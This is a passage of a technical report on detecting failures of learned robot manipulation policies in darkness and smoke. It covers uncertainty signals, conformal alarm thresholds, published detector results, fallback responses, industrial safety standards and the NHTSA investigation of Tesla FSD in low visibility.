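Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, use entropy instead of variance as their measure, because a policy may have several good options, such as passing an obstacle on either side. Samples that form a few tight groups have low entropy even if the groups are far apart, which avoids false alarms in good light. In the dark, however, two tight groups of reaches towards the cup's usual places would look much like a choice between two good options.

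According to *SAFE* (2025), drawing ten samples instead of one took 1.5 times as long with π0 and 2.2 times as long with a related model, π0-FAST. A faster method compares the overlapping parts of successive action chunks, which the policy has already produced. It can detect an arm that keeps changing direction. But it may miss a run of black frames, because the policy gets nearly the same image each time and its chunks may agree well. It can also miss an arm that doesn't move at all, because its chunks also agree.

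### Conflicting sensors and blocked commands

Disagreement between sensors is one of the few signals that can reveal when a confident policy is guessing. If a thermal camera and a colour camera place the same cup 20 cm apart, at least one is wrong. This check fails when smoke degrades both sensors or when neither detects a hand. Working sensors can also disagree about objects such as glass, so the check needs some tolerance.

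A safety filter provides another signal. If it keeps blocking the same movement, the policy has probably not detected the obstacle or can't find a way round it. The monitor can count these blocks or add up the sizes of the corrections. But the signal appears only when the arm is already close to an obstacle in the filter's model, so a reach towards an empty part of the table never triggers it.

### Setting the alarm threshold

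Conformal prediction can set an alarm threshold with the same rank formula that gives a safety filter its error bound. The engineer records 99 successful runs in normal conditions and notes the highest score in each. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the score with rank

(99 + 1) × (1 − 0.05) = 95,

counting from the smallest. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five, so the chance of a false alarm during the run is at most 5%.

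With only ten runs, the lowest false-alarm rate that the formula can guarantee is 1/11, or about 9%.

The calculation limits false alarms but not missed failures, so even a monitor that never raised an alarm would meet the limit. Suppose the 95th score is 3.1 and 60% of failing runs never score above 3. The monitor then misses at least 60% of failures and still meets the limit on false alarms.

Limiting missed failures requires data from failed runs. With 99 failed runs, the engineer can take the highest score from each and set the threshold at the fifth smallest of these, which would miss at most 5% of new failures of the same kind. If that threshold is 2 and the one from the successful runs is 3.1, no single threshold can meet the targets for both missed failures and false alarms. The engineer then needs a score that better separates failures from successes, or has to accept more errors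 of one kind.

Like the filter's error bound, neither limit holds in smoke if the calibration runs took place in clear air. A successful run in thin smoke may score above the threshold and cause a false alarm, while a failing run may score below it because its features have changed in a way absent from the monitor's data. Xu and colleagues saw false alarms on a real robot when they started with a crumpled towel and an unfamiliar spatula, or used a green towel. Most methods did worse in these tests with thresholds set under normal conditions, and some flagged nearly every successful run.

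### How well current detectors work

Most detectors apply a calibrated threshold to one or more of these signals. The table shows four such detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs not flagged. ROC-AUC is the chance, here in percent, that a failed run scores higher than a successful one, so guessing gives 50. F1 combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that were correct. Scores on different measures are not comparable.

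| Detector | Learns from failed runs | Result | Changes in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect | No | Balanced accuracy about 76% in simulation, 74% on robots | Raised camera, disturbed or unfamiliar towel |
| FIPER | No | Balanced accuracy 78% | Object sizes and shapes, starting and target positions |
| SAFE | Yes | ROC-AUC 78.0 | Unseen tasks |
| SAFECAST | Yes | F1 0.54 with π0, 0.81 with π0-FAST, on a real arm | Clutter, new objects and tasks, lighting, starting positions |

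The reported figures for FAIL-Detect, a method by Xu and colleagues, are averages of the best result in each setting. An engineer who has to choose one score in advance should expect somewhat worse results.

SAFE detects failures by feeding the VLA's last-layer features to a small network trained on successful and failed runs. On unseen simulated tasks, the best feature-distance method had a ROC-AUC of 73.9, and the best measure of variation between sampled actions had 70.8. *SAFE* describes simulated runs in which a policy missed its grasp but carried on to place the object, and the detector raised an alarm. An arm that reaches to the wrong place in the dark can make the same mistake, but the images in these runs were good.

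FIPER, by Römer and colleagues, combines two signals over the last few steps, unfamiliar features and uncertain actions. The table below compares an alarm that requires both signals with one that requires either. The researchers set the thresholds by conformal prediction or with a simple cut-off at each moment of the run.

| Signals required | Threshold | Failures detected | Successful runs left alone |
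|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Conformal, varying over time | 72% | 84% |
| Both | Conformal, constant | 59% | 87% |
| Both | Simple, varying over time | 91% | 65% |
| Either | Conformal, constant | 93% | 43% |
| Either | Simple, varying over time | 100% | 5% |

The version that detects 91% of failures has no guaranteed limit on false alarms, because a small chance of exceeding the cut-off at each moment adds up over a run. If 10 of 100 runs failed, this version would detect about nine of the failures but also interrupt about 31 of the 90 good runs, so more than three-quarters of its alarms would be false.

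Requiring both signals to trigger an alarm is risky in darkness. The features may be highly unfamiliar, but if the policy confidently follows its learned spatial prior, the other signal stays low and no alarm sounds. Römer and colleagues suggest letting either signal trigger the alarm where failures could endanger people. A robot for dark rooms could also let a simple image check trigger the alarm on its own.

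*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test in poor light. It added runs with distracting objects, altered backgrounds and reworded instructions to the data used to train and calibrate SAFE. Its tests on a real robot arm included changes in lighting, clutter, new objects and other variations, but the published averages don't separate lighting from the rest.

Those averages show that the problem is still hard. With π0, the extra data raised F1 from 0.41 to 0.54, but an alarm that always sounds would have scored 0.73 because most of the runs failed. With π0-FAST, SAFECAST scored 0.81, slightly better than the 0.77 such an alarm would have scored. The researchers also state that the method doesn't restore the conformal guarantee when conditions change arbitrarily.

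*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Bhatt, Scheutz and Topcu, November 2026) addresses the missing bound on failures with VLA-TuG, a detector designed to limit both missed failures and false alarms. On unseen tasks, both limits held in up to 86% of runs, compared with at most 21% for other methods. VLA-TuG also predicts the type of failure, which could help a robot choose its response. However, the limits failed in at least 14% of runs, so they are not yet a guarantee, and results on unseen tasks may not carry over to smoke.

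None of these results gives a detection rate for darkness or smoke. An engineer could measure one by dimming the light in steps, moving the object away from its usual place, and recording whether the alarm sounds before the gripper starts moving towards the wrong spot.

### After the alarm

The earlier an alarm sounds, the more harm it can prevent. On average, FIPER's detection came 30% of the way through the longest permitted run. If that limit is 20 seconds, the alarm sounds after six seconds, and a gripper moving at 10 cm/s can travel up to 60 cm in that time. The robot must also be able to interrupt an action chunk, or it will finish the movement that caused the alarm.

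Slowing down is the mildest response and costs little if the alarm is false. An arm moving at speed *v* that brakes at a rate *a* after a delay *t* travels

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*).

With a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², the arm needs about 11 cm to stop from 0.5 m/s but only 1.25 cm from 0.1 m/s. A robot could therefore slow down at a low threshold and stop at a higher one.

Holding still gives passing smoke time to clear and lets a camera take a longer exposure without blur. If the view stays poor, the arm can slowly retrace its recent path, using touch sensing. Backing out of an open drawer is usually safer than continuing to search inside it.

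A lamp can restore the view in darkness and help identify why the image is degraded. If objects become clear when the lamp comes on, the room was dark. If the image turns pale and loses contrast, smoke is the more likely cause, and the robot should switch the lamp off and rely on other sensors.

Handing control to a person works only if that person can see more than the policy's sensors provide. A remote operator who receives the same black image will have to guess, though perhaps more cautiously. The operator needs a thermal or radar view, or a colleague at the scene, and enough time to understand the situation. Until the operator responds, the robot must be able to stay safe without human help.

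### When stopping is unsafe

Stopping can leave a person in danger. An arm that has pinned someone's hand against the table should release it rather than hold its position. A gripper that stops while holding a pan of hot oil over a person may spill it if the grip weakens, and a robot that stops in a doorway can block an escape route. A walking or balancing robot would fall if it cut its motors.

Waiting in a fire also exposes the robot to more heat. If 2 kW of radiation reaches each square metre of its surface, a 26-second stop adds 52 kJ per square metre, as much as it would receive over the whole detour in Wagner and colleagues' simulation. The false stops in FireVLN-Bench would therefore be harmful, even though a stationary robot hits nothing.

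Engineers have to choose a fallback for each stage of a task. Before a grasp, holding still is usually enough. If the gripper is holding a hot pan, the arm might use its joint and touch sensors to lower the pan onto a mapped, heat-proof surface that it has kept clear. The fallback must not depend on the sensor whose failure triggered it, and engineers should also test it in the dark.

### "To Do or Not to Do"

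A robot can also try to avoid places where its policy's perception is poor. Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026), in *To Do or Not to Do*, define an execution guarantee under which the policy achieves its highest possible success rate if the arm stays inside a certain set of positions. They build this safe set from the demonstrations, without a model of the robot's dynamics.

Their software generates many gripper positions around the demonstrated paths and gives each two scores. The visibility score is highest when the target would appear in the centre of the camera image and falls to zero when it would be out of view. For the recognisability score, the software renders the view from that position using a 3D reconstruction of the scene, passes the rendered image through the policy's vision encoder, and measures its Mahalanobis distance *D* from the demonstration images. The score is exp(−*D*²/2),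 so it is 1 for a perfect match and 0.14 for a distance of 2.

The product of the two scores determines a function *h*, which is positive inside the safe set and negative where the target is not visible or not recognisable. A recovery controller then works much like the safety filter on the Franka arm, but the boundary is set by where the view becomes poor rather than by a wall.

Ahmed and colleagues tested two diffusion policies on lifting an object in simulation and sorting candy with a real Franka arm. The disturbed tests combined new starting positions, pushes during the run and an unfamiliar object. Each cell shows the success rates without and with recovery.

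| Task | Policy | Normal conditions | Disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated lifting | Crossway Diffusion | 91% → 100% | 48% → 90% |
| Simulated lifting | Diffusion Policy | 70% → 99% | 35% → 89% |
| Real candy sorting | Crossway Diffusion | 62% → 86% | 42% → 84% |
| Real candy sorting | Diffusion Policy | 68% → 85% | 45% → 83% |

These gains are large and required no retraining. Results were weaker for Crossway Diffusion when the simulated scene contained a similar-looking object of a different colour. Recovery raised its success rate from 52% to 78%, although the paper's text gives this second figure as above 86%.

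The guarantee covers finishing the task, and the researchers report no contact forces or collision counts. They assume that nothing new hides the target, which excludes smoke, and they did not test in darkness.

Darkness would be a deeper problem for the method. The safe set comes from pictures of a well-lit scene, so it would not change when the lights went out, and the controller would keep the arm where the view used to be good. Updating the set with live images would not help in complete darkness, because every position would be equally bad and *h* would give no direction for recovery. Updating is more promising in thin smoke, where moving closer to an object can improve the view. With an extinction coefficient of 1 per metre, moving a wrist camera from 1 m to 0.5 m from an object raises the share of the object's light that reaches the camera from 37% to 61%.

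### What safety standards require

A workplace that puts people near a robot should not depend on a learned monitor to protect them. The main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, appeared in a new edition in 2025, with one part for the robot and another for the complete installation. The second part includes rules for keeping a moving robot away from people, which earlier stood in a separate specification, ISO/TS 15066. The required distance is

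*S* = *v*ₕ(*T*ᵣ + *T*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*T*ᵣ + *B* + *C* + *Z*.

*v*ₕ and *v*ᵣ are the speeds of the person and the robot, *T*ᵣ is the system's reaction time and *T*ₛ is the robot's stopping time. *B* is the distance the robot covers while braking, *C* allows for a body part that enters the sensor's field before the sensor detects it, and *Z* covers errors in the measured positions. If the sensor doesn't measure the person's speed, the engineer assumes a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. For a robot moving at 0.5 m/s with a reaction time of 0.1 s and a stopping time of 0.3 s, and with *B* = 0.08 m, *C* = 0.2 m and *Z* = 0.05 m, the distance is 1.02 m. If smoke raises *Z* to 0.45 m, the distance becomes 1.42 m. The formula doesn't protect a person whom the sensor misses completely.

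The IEC 61496 series covers protective sensors such as light curtains and laser scanners. When one of these devices detects a person or an internal fault, it switches off its output signal and the machine stops. The tests for optical devices include interference from other light sources, and those for laser scanners also cover dirt on the window. These devices work in a dark room, but false returns from smoke or dust can stop the robot needlessly, and missing returns can leave a person undetected. The manufacturer has to state the conditions a device can tolerate, and the installer has to check that the workplace meets them. IEC TS 62998-1, a specification for newer kinds of sensors and combinations of them, directs developers to account for such environmental influences.

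Standards also commonly require protective functions on industrial robots to reach performance level d, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. A miss rate per failed run is a different measure from a failure rate per hour, but a monitor that misses 9% of failed runs is no substitute for a protective device.

### Tesla's warnings in fog, dust and glare

A case from driving shows what can happen when a system fails to detect that its view is poor. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) relies only on cameras and has a degradation detection system that should warn the driver when visibility is poor. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in October 2024 after a 2021 Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian, according to CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. The investigation originally covered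 three other crashes as well.

In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering 3,203,754 vehicles and nine incidents. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the regulator's finding that FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until "immediately before the crash occurred". It also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has since updated the detection system, but its analysis indicated that the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

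The case was still open in late July 2026, according to a report relayed by 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026). NHTSA had sent Tesla 24 requests for information on 2 July, with answers due by 12 August. One concerned an internal document whose title translates as "Radar saves us". NHTSA is also examining a 2024 change in which Tesla turned the warning for degraded vision from red to yellow and removed its sound. An engineering analysis is the last stage before NHTSA closes a case or pushes for a recall.

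Tesla told NHTSA that it had been unable to identify crashes consistently because of limits in its data and labelling. NHTSA believes there may have been more crashes than the reports show.
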